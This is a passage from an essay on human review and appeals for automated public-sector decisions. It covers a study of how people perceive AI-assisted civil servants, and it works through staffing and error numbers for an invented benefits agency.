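A single claimant would also probably struggle to enforce a right to calibration in court. She would need data on thousands of other people to show, for example, that outcomes the model rates as 90% likely happen only 60% of the time. Psyche recommends a mandatory audit or an ombudsman instead, which seems more practical. Grouping appeals, as Cohen and colleagues suggest, could link individual claims to audits, since a run of similar complaints gives an auditor a reason to test the whole model.

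### What affected people want from a human

Even a perfectly accurate machine might leave people feeling that nobody had listened to them. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied this with a system Amsterdam had planned for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes. Many were happy for AI to sort reports from neighbours, but wanted a civil servant who could correct errors and understand the circumstances. One wanted owners to be able to defend themselves, even though some might lie. Most also wanted to know the basis for the decision, including which rule they had supposedly broken.

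In an online experiment, 223 people read about a city where either AI alone or a civil servant using AI decided whether to send a warning. They rated the civil servant with AI as more capable and more benevolent than AI alone. But on average they didn't consider either benevolent, with scores of −0.49 for the civil servant with AI and −1.68 for AI alone on a scale from −3 to 3. People who thought the decision-maker was capable and principled also tended to find the process fair. Perceived benevolence made no significant difference after accounting for those two ratings.

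In the version with a civil servant, the civil servant took part in every decision from the start, so the experiment doesn't test review on appeal. Participants also judged a description, which would look the same whether the civil servant checked warnings carefully or approved them all without checking. But Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a person reviewed only low-confidence outputs, and participants found this no fairer than full automation. That result is discouraging for two-stage review, at least as a way to win people's trust.

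According to the same earlier study, being able to appeal seems to make a process feel fairer. But Yurrita and colleagues warn that improving the appeal may not help much if people already consider the decision-maker incompetent. In that case, the institution should first change how it makes the original decision.

### When review can wait

People can appeal only if they know about the decision, so the office has to send them a notice they can use. "We refused your advance because you earn £900 a month" lets the claimant with the back pay see at once what went wrong, whereas "Your application was unsuccessful" doesn't help anyone find a mistake. Giving the facts behind a decision also helps to satisfy Shavell's first assumption, because people can then better judge whether the decision was right.

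Appealing should take little time and effort. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of algorithms in public services, recommends more resources for the intermediaries who help people appeal, and suggests that systems offer to connect applicants with one instead of just listing a phone number. If the invented agency made appealing so easy that twice as many people in each group did it, reviewers would spend 185 hours and correct 120 errors. They would still correct far more errors per hour than they would with routing by score.

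However, waiting for appeals can fail if too many people appeal. KFF expects AI tools to help patients appeal denials, and such tools could make appealing almost effortless for everyone. If all 3,000 refused applicants appealed, full reviews would take 1,500 hours, and the agency has only 1,200. An agency that relies on appeals therefore needs a plan, such as a short preliminary check, for a surge like the one at the Japan Patent Office.

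The harm must also be *reversible*. If an office wrongly refuses a parking permit, it can grant one a month later and refund the fines. A refusal that could make a claimant lose her home needs human review before it takes effect.

Some harm is reversible only if the office suspends the decision during the appeal. Michigan could have waited to collect a penalty until the deadline to appeal had passed and a person had heard any appeal. But suspension can attract weak appeals. If an office keeps paying a benefit of £100 a week during a ten-week appeal and never asks for it back, even someone with no chance of winning gains £1,000 by appealing. The office can reduce this incentive by deciding appeals quickly. It could also reclaim the money from people who lose, but that would deter some people with a good case.

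Finally, the office needs a *sample audit* of the decisions nobody appealed, including approvals. The invented agency could spend 150 hours a month reviewing 150 unappealed refusals and 150 approvals. If appeals worked as Shavell hoped, the unappealed refusals would contain hardly any errors. In the example with 185 appeals, 175 of the 2,815 unappealed refusals are wrong, so a careful auditor would find about nine errors in her sample of 150. She could then phone those people and ask why they didn't appeal.
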